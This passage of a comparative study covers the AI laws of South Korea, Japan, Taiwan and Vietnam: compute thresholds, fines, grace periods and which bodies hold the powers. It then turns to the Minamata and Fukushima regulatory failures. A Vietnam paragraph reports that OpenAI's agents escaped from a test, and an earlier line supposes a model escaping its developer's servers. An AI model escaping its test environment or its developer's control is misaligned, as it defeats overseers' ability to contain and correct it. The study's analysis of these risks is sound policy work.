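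*어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports a talk in which the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned that a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications could claim to be outside the Act. The Act regulates companies that "provide" AI, whereas the bank provides loans and uses the AI only internally. An applicant might then never learn that AI had scored the application, and so would not know to challenge the result. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but did not say that the reading was correct. If it is correct, the Act might also exempt a very capable model that a laboratory uses only internally, the same gap as in China's generative AI rules.

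### The computing threshold

The safety duties for very large models apply only if a model was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, uses the most advanced technology, and is likely to have broad and significant effects on fundamental rights.

The first condition is a total of 10^26 operations. Several commentators, including Lee, mistakenly treat it as a speed in operations per second. A data centre that performed 10^19 operations per second would reach the total after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models is 10^25 operations, a tenth as high.

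Training computation is easy to count, but it is a rough measure of danger, because a developer with better methods can train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The other two conditions narrow the rule further, and both require judgement, so the ministry could decide that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is exempt. The third condition is also poorly suited to loss of control, because a model that tried to escape from its developer's servers would be dangerous long before it had affected many people's rights.

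The ministry said in January 2026 that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. That may have changed, because American companies have since released much stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is hard for outsiders to tell because companies seldom publish how much computation they used.

Given this and the ministry's view of high-impact AI, only one of the Act's three sets of duties, the rules on notices and labels, applied to anyone in Korea on the day the Act came into force.

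### Who holds the powers

The Ministry of Science and ICT holds nearly all of the government's powers under the AI Basic Act. It draws up the AI promotion plan (Foley & Lardner, *South Korea National Assembly Passes New AI Bill*). It also wrote the Act's enforcement decree, decides on request whether a product is high-impact, receives the reports on very large models, and issues orders and fines. It runs a help desk for companies through the Korea Software Industry Association, a trade body.

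In Korea, the growth ministry is also the AI regulator. This is the simplest form of joint mandate, and it supports the placement expectation more strongly than anything in China's AI rules. The CAC needed other ministries' agreement to the Interim Measures, but it is not a growth ministry.

The ministry plans to spend far more on developing AI than on making it safe. Its proposed budget for 2027 gives 6.149 trillion won to AI models, computing and data, and 27.4 billion won to AI safety and trust, according to figures a member of the National Assembly obtained for 박's *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (2026). That is a ratio of 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024. The ratio makes safety look more neglected than it is, because chips cost far more than the people who test models, and one purchase of servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won. Still, safety spending is due to rise by only 36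 percent, while spending on performance is due to rise by 116 percent.

A committee chaired by the president sits above the ministry. The Act called it the National AI Committee, and the government renamed it the National AI Strategy Committee. Parliament wrote the new name into law on 30 December 2025, in an amendment that merged nine bills, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). Yoo (2025), in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*, adds that the amendment strengthened support for the industry and left the penalties unchanged. The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, sees the new name as a move from oversight to growth. The shift was probably smaller than Min suggests, because the original committee already had to deliberate on investment and infrastructure as well as regulation.

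The AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024, a month before parliament passed the Act that gave it a legal basis. It evaluates risks and does research but cannot approve or stop a release, as its director, Kim Myung-joo, said in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. The director named access to models as the institute's main unsolved problem, since companies do not grant access simply because it wants to run a test. So far it has evaluated models from the state's programme to develop Korean foundation models, and has helped the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly test AI before they put it to use.

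Kim wants other countries to accept Korean test results so that companies need not repeat the tests abroad. Taiwan's exporters once illustrated this commercial case for safety. It gives the institute a reason to be rigorous, but no way to examine a model without the developer's consent.

Korea's data protection agency is outside this arrangement. Min argues that meaningful oversight of AI will have to come from the country's data protection law, which has a strong agency to enforce it. If that agency forced a favoured company to change a product over the science ministry's objections, the placement expectation would look much weaker.

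### A fine of 30 million won

The Act has no criminal penalties for companies that break its safety rules. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. According to the law firm Cooley, companies can be fined if they do not tell users that they use AI, do not appoint a local representative when required, refuse an inspection or disobey an order. A company that fails to label its output is first ordered to correct this and is fined only if it does not comply.

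Such penalties are trivial for a large provider, although Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) calls them "hefty". A foreign company with no Korean office must appoint a representative if its revenue reached 1 trillion won in the previous year. For a company of exactly that size, the maximum fine of 30 million won is 0.003 percent of annual revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover for the worst violations, which would be 70 billion won for the same company.

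The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. Suspension would hurt a company far more than the fine, but the maximum fine for defying the order is also 30 million won. A Korean developer might comply anyway because the same ministry allocates computing power and research funding, while foreign companies that need neither have less reason to. If companies comply for this reason, the ministry's leverage comes more from industrial policy than from the Act.

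The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, during which most of its powers are suspended. According to Shin & Kim, the grace period covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines, although it is often described as a delay to fines. The ministry still has those powers in law but will use them only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. This forbearance, announced in advance and with an exception for grave harm, closely matches the timing expectation.

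Korea's case is also relevant to how states choose policy instruments. Korea passed a statute with fines, as one would expect of a democracy, and the law has the form used by regulatory states. In the act's first year, however, the ministry has worked mostly through guidelines, consultations and a help desk instead of fines.

### Symbol, safeguard or burden

Min calls the Act's regulatory functions "largely symbolic" because of delay and narrow scope. Ministry documents said the grace period was meant to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry could have used the decree to add new kinds of high-impact AI to the list but chose not to. The decree also excuses companies that only use someone else's AI from taking separate measures if the developer has met its obligations. Min was writing about the draft decree of September 2025. The ministry later admitted that the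 strictest duties covered nobody, which strengthens Min's argument.

Officials reply that Korea was the first country to make the safety of frontier models, the most advanced ones, a legal duty. "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going," deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man said of the Act. The claim to be first is doubtful, since the EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Such duties are also becoming common. New York has begun to register the companies its AI safety law will cover, and Australia is planning its own law, according to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026).

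The officials' argument still has some merit. A voluntary framework such as TC260's gives a regulator nothing to enforce, whereas Korea's ministry can demand a risk assessment from the developer of any model that meets the conditions. Because those conditions are in a decree, the government could also loosen them to cover more models without a new law from parliament. But a duty that covers no model is easy to adopt. The leading American developers also already publish risk assessments voluntarily, so even a lower threshold might amount to what Wade would call small followership.

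Start-ups expect the Act to have real effects. In a December 2025 survey of 101 of them, only 2 percent had a compliance plan and were carrying it out. According to Ynetnews, Lim Jung-wook, co-head of the Startup Alliance, which ran the survey, said founders felt "a bit of resentment" at having to go first. The group's members worry that vague rules will push companies towards safe, dull products.

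*사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) describes 19 requests that the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, sent the ministry in October 2026. The federation wants a clear exemption for ordinary in-house tools, and it objects that the Act defines generative AI so broadly that software which only predicts a score might need a label. Its most reasonable complaint is that the ministry had not finished the rules. The ministry published a draft notice on high-impact duties in March and one on the safety of very large models in July, but had finalized neither by late October.

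Both complaints can be true. The fine is too small to change what a large company does, while every company that tries to obey the law has to bear the cost of working out what it means, which is hardest on those without lawyers. A short, clear duty with a large penalty would address both Min's complaint and the start-ups'. So far, the government has promised to clarify the law but has not changed the penalty.

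Civil-society groups, by contrast, say the Act protects users too little. Lee reports that Korea's human rights commission expects the decree's vague wording to create loopholes. Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, has pointed out that the Act also does too little to compensate people harmed by AI.

### How much Korea took from Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act resembles the EU's AI law. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Korean law as following the EU's and Colorado's. Both the Korean and EU laws grade AI by risk, require companies to label synthetic content, and use training computation to identify the most powerful models. If Korea had simply copied the EU, the state of its own industry would explain little about the Act.

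Korean legislators introduced their first AI bill nine months before the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so Korea did not get the idea of an AI law from the EU. Much of the final text may still have come from the EU, since the National Assembly passed the law only after the EU had adopted its own. Korea then brought its whole law into force while the EU was still phasing in and delaying parts of its Act.

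Korea changed the EU's rules in several ways, each of which favours companies. It raised the computing threshold tenfold and added two conditions, set a small flat fine instead of one based on turnover, left out the outright bans, and put the rules inside a law that mostly promotes the industry. Copying the EU therefore explains the Act's categories well but explains little about how strict its rules are, which is where Korea's industrial aims had the most influence.

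A technology race could also explain this leniency. Bae's argument was about catching up, which supports the developmental account, but the government's stated goal of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers suggests a race. The Korean case alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a country trying to catch up quickly has both motives.

### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, without relying on the computing threshold alone. Others would require companies to limit in advance what an AI agent may do, add AI that manages workers to the high-impact list, or exempt simple edits such as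 colour correction from the labelling requirement for AI-generated content. All nine were still pending in August.

The government preferred to clarify. In September it began revising its guidelines on what counts as high-impact, according to 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). It also started work on a national AI safety plan, which 이데일리's *‘국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜’ 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동* (2026) links to the top-three goal.

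On 6 November the strategy committee adopted principles for all future AI legislation. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that under these principles, ministries should clarify existing duties instead of adding new ones. They should legislate quickly if a danger to life, health or basic rights from AI misuse has become real and existing laws cannot handle it. Korea has now adopted as policy something close to what developmental-state theory only implies, which is that a government will wait for harm to appear before it tightens the rules.

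At the same meeting, the committee set up seven task forces, including one on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This makes it harder to say that Korea ignores distant risks. The superintelligence task force is to propose ten additions to the national AI plan by June 2027, but it has no regulatory powers. Another task force is to test at least ten combinations of Korean models and Korean chips. The selectivity expectation is therefore only partly wrong here, because Korea has studied the danger and written a law for it but has not yet made any company act on it.

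The grace period ends in January 2027 unless the ministry extends it. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for an extension because the notice on high-impact duties was still not final, according to 김 (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*. The employers have a fair case, since a company that builds its systems around a draft may have to rebuild them. But the ministry left the notice unfinished, and if it grants the extension for that reason, it will be using its own delay as an excuse not to enforce the law.

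## AI laws in Japan, Taiwan and Vietnam

Japan, Taiwan and Vietnam all passed AI laws in 2025. As in South Korea, each gave the main responsibility for AI to a body that also promotes the industry. The laws differ widely in what they require of companies. Japan's has no penalties, Taiwan's leaves most duties to later rules, and Vietnam's can make a hospital pay for harm caused by a high-risk system even if the hospital broke no rule. Japan and Taiwan are democracies and Vietnam is a one-party state like China, so comparing their laws gives some evidence of how much a country's political system affects its approach to AI.

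### Japan: guidance without penalties

In early 2024 the Japanese government signalled that it preferred strong regulation of AI, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. But the law that parliament approved on 28 May 2025 took a lighter approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* describes it as "innovation-first". The whole law was in force by 1 September.

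The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (official English version, Japanese Law Translation, 2025) puts an AI headquarters inside the cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and a minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. Its main tasks are to draft the AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet must approve, and to coordinate policies that promote AI. Ministers who care more about consumers or the environment therefore have a seat, but the headquarters' stated purpose is to promote AI.

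The Act aims to keep the ability to develop AI in Japan and to make the industry more competitive abroad. The government is to share computing facilities and data, train specialists and use AI in its own offices. The first principle of the AI Basic Plan is to promote innovation while reducing risks.

Companies' only firm duty is to cooperate with the measures that national and local governments adopt. Under the same article, they should also use AI actively and create new industries. For safety, the government writes guidelines in line with international norms, studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. Companies that ignore the advice face no penalty under the Act. Other laws still apply to the harms the Act mentions, such as crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement.

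This is close to the administrative guidance that Johnson praised, but written into a statute. MITI, however, could withhold foreign technology from a firm that ignored its advice, and the AI headquarters has no similar power. It can offer computing power and data, which a Japanese start-up may badly need but a large American developer does not. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* advises foreign companies to take the Act into account, but the government has little leverage over them if they don't.

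The Act also does not mention Japan's AI Safety Institute, so it gives the institute no power to inspect a model or delay its release. Unless another law grants that power, the institute depends on developers' consent, as South Korea's does.

Japan could still tighten its rules. The Act allows "other necessary measures" beyond advice, commits the government to legislating where needed, and requires it to review how the law is working. Because officials are supposed to base new measures on cases of actual harm, tightening would probably come after an accident or a scandal.

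### Taiwan: principles first, duties later

Taiwan's legislature passed the AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). It took effect on 14 January 2026, according to another firm, Lee and Li.

In Taiwan, officials and legislators disagreed about who should run AI policy. Chuang and Kuo, in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*, report that the cabinet moved the job from the National Science and Technology Council to the Ministry of Digital Affairs while coordinating the draft. The final Act gave it back to the council. The ministry must write a risk classification system for AI in line with international practice, and a special committee under the cabinet oversees AI policy as a whole. Chuang and Kuo found it unclear whether the council or the ministry would manage the detailed rules.

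The dispute resembles the rivalry between Chinese ministries that Zeng described, but whichever side won, a body that promotes AI would have been responsible for safety. The science council is drafting the national guidelines for AI development. *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, a page by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, presents the law as a way to speed up industrial innovation. In May 2026, the cabinet announced the special committee, which has a joint mandate to "promote and oversee AI affairs" (Taipei Times, 2026).

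The Act requires the government to promote AI research and applications while giving priority to social welfare, digital equity, innovation and national competitiveness, according to the Taipei Times (2025). It also calls for budget support and open data, according to Baker McKenzie.

The Act's seven principles include human autonomy, safety, transparency and accountability. They are directions to the government on how to promote AI, so they contain little that a company could clearly violate. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the law a guiding framework for future policies and regulations. A company's obligations, and the fines for failing to meet them, will depend mostly on those regulations and on existing law.

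Taiwan therefore provides good evidence about where developmental states place AI oversight, but almost none about which regulatory instruments they use. Its approach will resemble Japan's if the digital ministry's risk classes become a reference document for other ministries. It will be closer to South Korea's if legislators attach binding duties and fines to those classes.

### Vietnam: a binding law that became milder

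Vietnam moved much faster than South Korea, which took more than four years. The government asked the Ministry of Science and Technology for a draft in late August 2025 and had one by late September, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December, with nearly 91 percent in favour, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It replaced AI provisions in another law that had been in force for only two months.

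The September draft of Vietnam's AI law borrowed heavily from the EU. It set four risk levels and banned systems in the highest. Developers of general-purpose models that posed "systemic risks" had to test them with simulated attacks and report incidents, and the largest fines were linked to a company's global revenue. VIBonline's *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao* (2025), the draft of 10 October, also provided for a national AI commission chaired by the prime minister.

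Vietnam dropped most of these provisions before passing the law. A later draft removed requirements for foreign providers to register and to store data in Vietnam, reduced the duties for general-purpose models and set fines of up to 2 percent of global revenue, according to MLex's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*. The final law has neither the commission nor the duties for general-purpose models. It also has three risk levels instead of four and no fines based on revenue, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025). China had similarly softened its Interim Measures two years earlier.

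#### One ministry with two jobs

Vietnam's science ministry is responsible for AI nationwide under the final *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It receives companies' notices about risky systems, and it proposed the official list of high-risk AI. It will also set up the national AI development fund and clusters of AI companies, according to VietNamNet's *Risk-based, human-centred governance*. Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam strengthens legal framework to promote AI cooperation and investment* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the ministry was working on its approach to AI risk while encouraging foreign companies to invest. Dropping the prime minister's commission removed a body that could have settled disputes between the science ministry and other ministries.

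The incentives are generous. AI companies qualify for the highest level of support that several other laws allow, and the state gives AI products priority in its purchases. The fund may accept the risk that projects fail. Small companies can get vouchers for computing power and help with the cost of safety assessments, which weakens the common argument that rules should be lenient because start-ups can't afford to comply.

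Companies can also apply to test a product in a regulatory sandbox. A ministry, a provincial government or the Ministry of Public Security approves the trial and sets its place, length and limits, according to Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026). Approval does not give a company the right to launch the product, but under the law, officials may use the trial's results to recognise a safety assessment or reduce the company's duties.

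#### What companies must do

*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026), the government's own translation, defines the three risk levels. High-risk systems can significantly harm life, health, rights or national security. Medium-risk systems can mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk.

Suppose Lakeside, the invented start-up from Hangzhou, offers its chatbot in Vietnam. It would probably classify the chatbot as medium-risk, write a short file explaining why, and notify the science ministry through an online portal before launch. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a law firm's account of the implementing rules, explains that the portal issues an identification code automatically. In China, Lakeside would have waited months while officials tested the chatbot. But the Vietnamese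 portal had not opened by early June 2026, three months after the law took effect.

If a serious incident occurs, Lakeside must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities, within 72 hours in urgent cases. It also has to mark synthetic audio, images and video so that a machine can recognise them.

Vietnam requires a safety assessment of high-risk AI systems before use. The prime minister's *List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), issued on 30 June, identifies these systems. Systems not on the list are exempt from the high-risk duties, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The list has 46 entries, 31 of them in transport, and covers uses such as automated exams, lending and air traffic control. It does not include general-purpose models.

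Many entries on the list apply only if no person reviews the system's decisions. For example, an automated lending system is not covered if a credit officer independently approves each loan. This encourages human oversight, but a bank might be tempted to have an officer approve whatever the system recommends.

Vietnam's list lets a provider assess its own driverless vehicle, but a system that infers people's ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes needs a certificate from an outside body. Other safety rules for vehicles may explain part of the difference. Even so, Vietnam applies some of its strictest checks to officials' use of AI on minorities, which is not an obvious priority for a state concerned mainly with growth.

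Systems already in use, and those launched in the six months after the list took effect in August, have until 1 March 2027 to comply with these high-risk duties. Existing systems in health, education and finance have until September 2027. The authorities can suspend a system before its deadline if it threatens serious damage.

#### Who pays when something goes wrong

Vietnam's most unusual rule concerns compensation. If a surgical robot on the high-risk list injures a patient, the hospital must normally compensate the patient, even if the hospital followed every rule. It can recover the money from the robot's maker only if the two have agreed to this. Chinese courts, by contrast, usually require an injured person to prove fault.

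The rule gives hospitals and banks a reason to demand safer products or better contracts. A large foreign supplier may refuse to accept the liability, leaving the Vietnamese customer to bear the cost. If lawsuits under the rule changed what companies build, that would be evidence against the instruments expectation, but there has been little time for anyone to sue.

Fines are less developed, since the law leaves them to a government decree. A separate draft decree for the digital technology industry, described by index.vn, would cap fines for organisations at 200 million dong, or less than $8,000. The highest fines, of 150 to 200 million dong, would apply to companies that falsify documents to obtain special investment incentives. Using digital technology to harm national security or social order would carry a fine of 70 to 140 million dong. The draft therefore sets higher fines for cheating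 on subsidies than for some kinds of harm, although officials could also suspend a company's operations for up to two years. One would expect this emphasis from Amsden's account of South Korea, where officials policed the conditions attached to cheap credit.

### Does the political system matter?

Vietnam resembles China most in its concern for public order. Its law prohibits fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order, and exempts AI used only for defence and security. The October draft of the law had also banned AI intended to oppose the state, but removing that clause probably changed little, because the final law still forbids using AI for anything illegal. In May 2026 the Ministry of Public Security proposed tougher penalties for AI-made falsehoods, according to Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026).

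But Vietnam did not copy China's main instrument, and has no equivalent of the 31 risks, the refusal tests or the months of trial by officials. The IAPP calls Vietnam's law a clear case of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to other countries. A single-party state can evidently regulate chatbots without first testing each one for political content. Vietnam may rely on its other controls over online speech to restrict such content.

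As written, the rules in Japan and Vietnam reverse the theory's prediction that democracies will rely more on statutes and courts, and single-party states more on discretion. Japan, a democracy, chose guidance, while Vietnam, a single-party state, imposed binding duties and made some deployers liable without fault. South Korea, also a democracy, chose a statute with small fines. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea differ from one another as much as they differ from Vietnam.

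The contrast is weaker in practice. Roughly half of the Vietnamese law's 35 articles leave important details to the government, and the prime minister can decide who carries the high-risk duties by changing a list, so the statute is detailed but still allows broad discretion. A Japanese official would probably need a new law from parliament to compel an AI company to do something, whereas a Vietnamese official might need only a new decree. Vietnam does look more like China than Japan does in terms of who can change the rules.

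Japan, Taiwan and Vietnam have different politics, but all three gave AI oversight to bodies that also promote the technology. Japan's choice is striking because its earlier failures in nuclear safety helped to inspire the expectation that governments separate promoters from regulators. The three governments may have combined the roles to keep oversight from slowing the industry. A less suspicious explanation is that science and technology bodies got the job because they understand AI best. It would be easier to tell which explanation is right if one of these bodies had reason to stop a product it had paid to develop, but none of the three laws has yet produced such a case.

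### Does importing models make a state stricter?

The most capable models come from American and Chinese companies, so Japan, Taiwan and Vietnam import much of the AI that might be dangerous. In principle, this should make them stricter. A state that is lenient to protect its own developers has less reason to be lenient with foreign ones, and strict rules might even give local companies time to catch up.

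Vietnam's drafts moved in the opposite direction. Officials removed burdens on foreign providers and on general-purpose models, the products Vietnam is most likely to import. Although importing weakens one motive for leniency, it creates another, because an importer needs access to those models and a small market has little power to make their developers accept costly conditions. Vietnam was also trying to attract investment from the same companies.

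Vietnam is a mixed case because it also wants its own models. The law gives priority to general-purpose AI and to language models for Vietnamese and minority languages, so lighter duties help domestic developers too. Vietnam's rules are stricter on control than on safety testing. Important AI applications in essential sectors must run on national infrastructure if the prime minister lists them, and some foreign providers of high-risk systems need a commercial presence or a representative in the country. These rules resemble MITI's control over imported technology, although Vietnam does not require officials to approve each import.

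One practical argument for regulating uses instead of models is that Vietnam can inspect a hospital in Hanoi much more easily than a data centre in California. But this approach leaves the countries that build the models to manage the risk of losing control over AI, whereas South Korea's duties for very large models at least let a ministry demand a report. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, the Vietnamese science ministry's research institute responded to calls to slow AI development. Viet Nam News' *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026) quotes the institute's view that one incident did not show AI in general to be out of control. The ministry considered its law sufficient. The law prohibits people from disabling human control over AI and lets officials suspend a system after a serious incident. However, Vietnam abandoned the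 draft that would have required powerful models to be tested beforehand for behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents.

The three laws answer the same four questions as follows:

| | Japan | Taiwan | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Headquarters of all ministers, chaired by the prime minister | Science council and a cabinet committee; the digital ministry classifies risks | Ministry of Science and Technology |
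| What the law promotes | Domestic research, shared computing and data, wider use of AI | Research, applications, open data, competitiveness | Domestic models, infrastructure, a fund, clusters and sandboxes |
| Companies' safety duties | Cooperate with government measures | Mostly left to later rules | Classify systems, notify the ministry, label content, report incidents; assess listed high-risk systems |
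| What happens to violators | Guidance and advice; no penalties in the Act | Mostly left to later rules and existing law | Suspension or recall, compensation, and fines to be set by decree |

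## Industrial pollution and nuclear safety in Japan

Under the AI laws of Japan, Taiwan and Vietnam, no body that promotes AI has yet had to decide whether to stop a product it wants to succeed. Japan's industry ministry, called MITI until 2001 and METI since, faced that decision twice in older industries. In 1959 it let a chemical company keep discharging mercury into the sea. Half a century later, the ministry's nuclear safety agency let an electricity company delay protecting its reactors against earthquakes and tsunamis.

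### Mercury at Minamata

Chisso's factory at Minamata, on the island of Kyushu, used mercury as a catalyst to make acetaldehyde, a raw material for plastics and synthetic fibres. The process turned some of the mercury into methylmercury, which damages the nervous system. The methylmercury flowed into the bay with the waste water, built up in fish and poisoned the people who ate them. The factory's hospital reported the disease to the local health centre on 1 May 1956. By January 1957 doctors had identified 54 patients, 17 of whom had died, according to *Xs v. Japan and Kumamoto Prefecture*, a law journal's summary of a later court case.

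In November 1956 a team at Kumamoto University blamed the disease on fish from Minamata Bay and suspected waste water from Chisso's factory, but it took until 22 July 1959 to conclude that the poison was mercury. The European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*, a history by three medical researchers, explains part of the delay. When the team asked which organic compounds the factory made, Chisso mentioned only vinyl chloride, so the team spent years studying the wrong process. In October 1959 the director of Chisso's hospital produced the disease in a cat by giving it waste from acetaldehyde production. Chisso kept the result secret and stopped the experiments.

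The government could have acted without identifying the poison. Food safety law allowed a prefecture to ban the sale of the fish, and Shizuoka Prefecture had used it in 1950 to ban shellfish contaminated with an unknown toxin. Kumamoto Prefecture asked the health ministry whether it could do the same. The ministry replied in September 1957 that it could not, because there was no clear evidence that all the fish in the area were poisonous. A lawyer later asked the official responsible why he had been so cautious about the fish but had gone beyond the law to import vaccine during a polio outbreak. He replied that "Chisso never existed behind the polio outbreak."

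### How the industry ministry resisted

Chisso was important to Japan's growth plans. Japan was running a trade deficit, and by 1959 Chisso made 85 percent of the country's octanol, a plastics ingredient that Japan had previously imported. According to the European Environment Agency, MITI officials sent weekly demands to the water quality section of the Economic Planning Agency never to ban Chisso's discharge, arguing that economic growth would be impossible if such a big company had to stop.

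The evidence for these demands comes from *Lest we should repeat the tragedy of Minamata disease* (1999), by the Social Scientific Study Group on Minamata Disease. A state research institute convened the group, which included long-standing critics of officials and doctors who had treated the victims. Its chairman reported that members with very different views had agreed on almost the whole text, so the report is hard to dismiss as one side's version.

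MITI also disputed the science. At a meeting of ministries on 11 November 1959, its representative pointed out that similar factories had caused no such disease, and that nobody had shown how the inorganic mercury Chisso used could become organic. Both objections were reasonable, though Chisso's researchers had answered the second in 1951 in unpublished work. The next day a health ministry committee named organic mercury as the cause but did not mention the factory. The government dissolved the committee a day later.

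MITI had objected that other factories using the same process had not caused Minamata disease. Only more victims could provide the proof this objection required. In 1965, the disease appeared in Niigata, downstream from a Showa Denko plant that made acetaldehyde the same way, which refuted the objection.

In October 1959 MITI told Chisso to close a drainage channel that had spread methylmercury to new villages, and to install a treatment plant. These instructions were administrative guidance of the kind that Johnson praised, and Chisso followed them within about two months. But the plant could not remove methylmercury. *Lessons from Minamata Disease and Mercury Management in Japan*, a booklet by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, describes how the plant raised local hopes and calmed the dispute. That December Chisso also paid the patients "consolation" money, on condition that they would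 ask for no more even if the factory proved to be the cause.

Chisso obeyed MITI quickly, which makes it hard to argue that the ministry was too weak to protect the public. MITI had the influence over firms that developmental-state theory describes, and it used that influence to get Chisso to install a treatment plant that did not affect production.

### Why the discharge stopped

Chisso stopped making acetaldehyde at Minamata in May 1968, twelve years after the hospital's report. On 26 September the government announced that the factory had caused the disease.

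By then the coal-based process for making acetaldehyde was nearly obsolete. *From Coal to Petroleum* (Nagai, 2025) traces how Japanese companies switched to making it from oil, a method with cheaper raw materials. MITI adopted the change as policy in December 1959. The new method supplied 40 percent of national output in 1964, 70 percent in 1965 and all of it by 1969. Chisso's own petrochemical business had switched by 1964.

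The government admitted the cause once doing so no longer threatened production, though no document shows that officials waited until the old process had ended before they named it. This timing counts against the view that visible harm makes a developmental state tighten its rules, because the harm had been visible since 1956. Parliament then passed or revised 14 pollution laws in a single session in 1970, a change as abrupt as the timing expectation implies. But by 1970 Japan had also had a second outbreak, large protests and fifteen years of rapid growth, and any of these could have been the trigger.

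Even in purely financial terms, the delay cost more than it saved. The environment ministry's booklet reproduces a 1991 estimate that the damage around Minamata Bay cost 12.6 billion yen a year, about a hundred times what Chisso spent each year on controlling pollution. Officials in 1959 could not have known that figure. They were weighing the illness against the factory's output, which they could measure, but nobody had investigated the extent of the illness.

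### What the Supreme Court decided

In 1982 a group of Minamata disease victims who had moved to the Osaka area sued Chisso, the state and Kumamoto Prefecture. They refused the political settlement that other groups accepted in 1995, and won in the Supreme Court on 15 October 2004. The Japan Times' *Top court holds state to account for Minamata* (2004) describes the ruling as the court's first on the government's responsibility for the disease.

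The court found that by the end of November 1959 the state knew many people were ill or dead, could have recognised that the cause was very probably organic mercury from Chisso's factory, and could have measured the mercury in the waste water. Two water quality laws therefore obliged the authorities to designate the bay and set a limit. In December the industry minister should have ordered Chisso to clean its waste water or suspend the process. *A Minamata Verdict and an Administrative Travesty* (Kamata, 2004) quotes the court as calling the failure to act "remarkably lacking in rationality" and illegal. The court held that the state owed damages to people harmed by the fish after that point.

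The ministry adopted the plan that would eventually replace the process in the same month that, according to the court, the minister should have stopped the process.

The judgment strongly supports the placement expectation. The legal power to halt a chemical factory belonged to the minister whose main task was to help such factories grow. But the health ministry, which had no such task, also declined to use its powers, as did the prefecture. Putting another ministry in charge of the water quality laws would have removed one obstacle, but MITI would still have sent that ministry its weekly demands.

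### A nuclear safety agency inside METI

After the oil crises of the 1970s, Japan pursued nuclear power as determinedly as it had once pursued heavy industry. From 2001 the main regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which was part of METI, the ministry promoting reactors. NISA's officials were METI career staff who changed posts every few years. They could inspect reactors in one job and promote nuclear power in the next, and they depended on METI for advancement in both.

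On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Parliament appointed an independent commission, the first in Japan's constitutional history, which had the power to demand documents and interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), published by the National Diet of Japan, concluded that the accident was "manmade" and that regulators had become captives of the industry.

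According to the report, NISA and TEPCO both knew from 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and that one higher than the official estimate could stop the seawater pumps and damage the reactor cores. NISA issued no specific instructions, published nothing and kept no records of its advice. It had adopted an engineering society's method for estimating tsunamis without examining it, although the power companies had improperly taken part in writing the method. TEPCO used a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was improbable, then argued that probability calculations were too uncertain to act on.

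NISA was also lax about earthquake safety. New guidelines in 2006 required companies to recheck their plants by June 2009. TEPCO moved its own deadline to January 2016, and NISA tacitly accepted the delay. TEPCO found that many parts needed strengthening, but it had strengthened none of them at the three oldest reactors when the 2011 earthquake struck.

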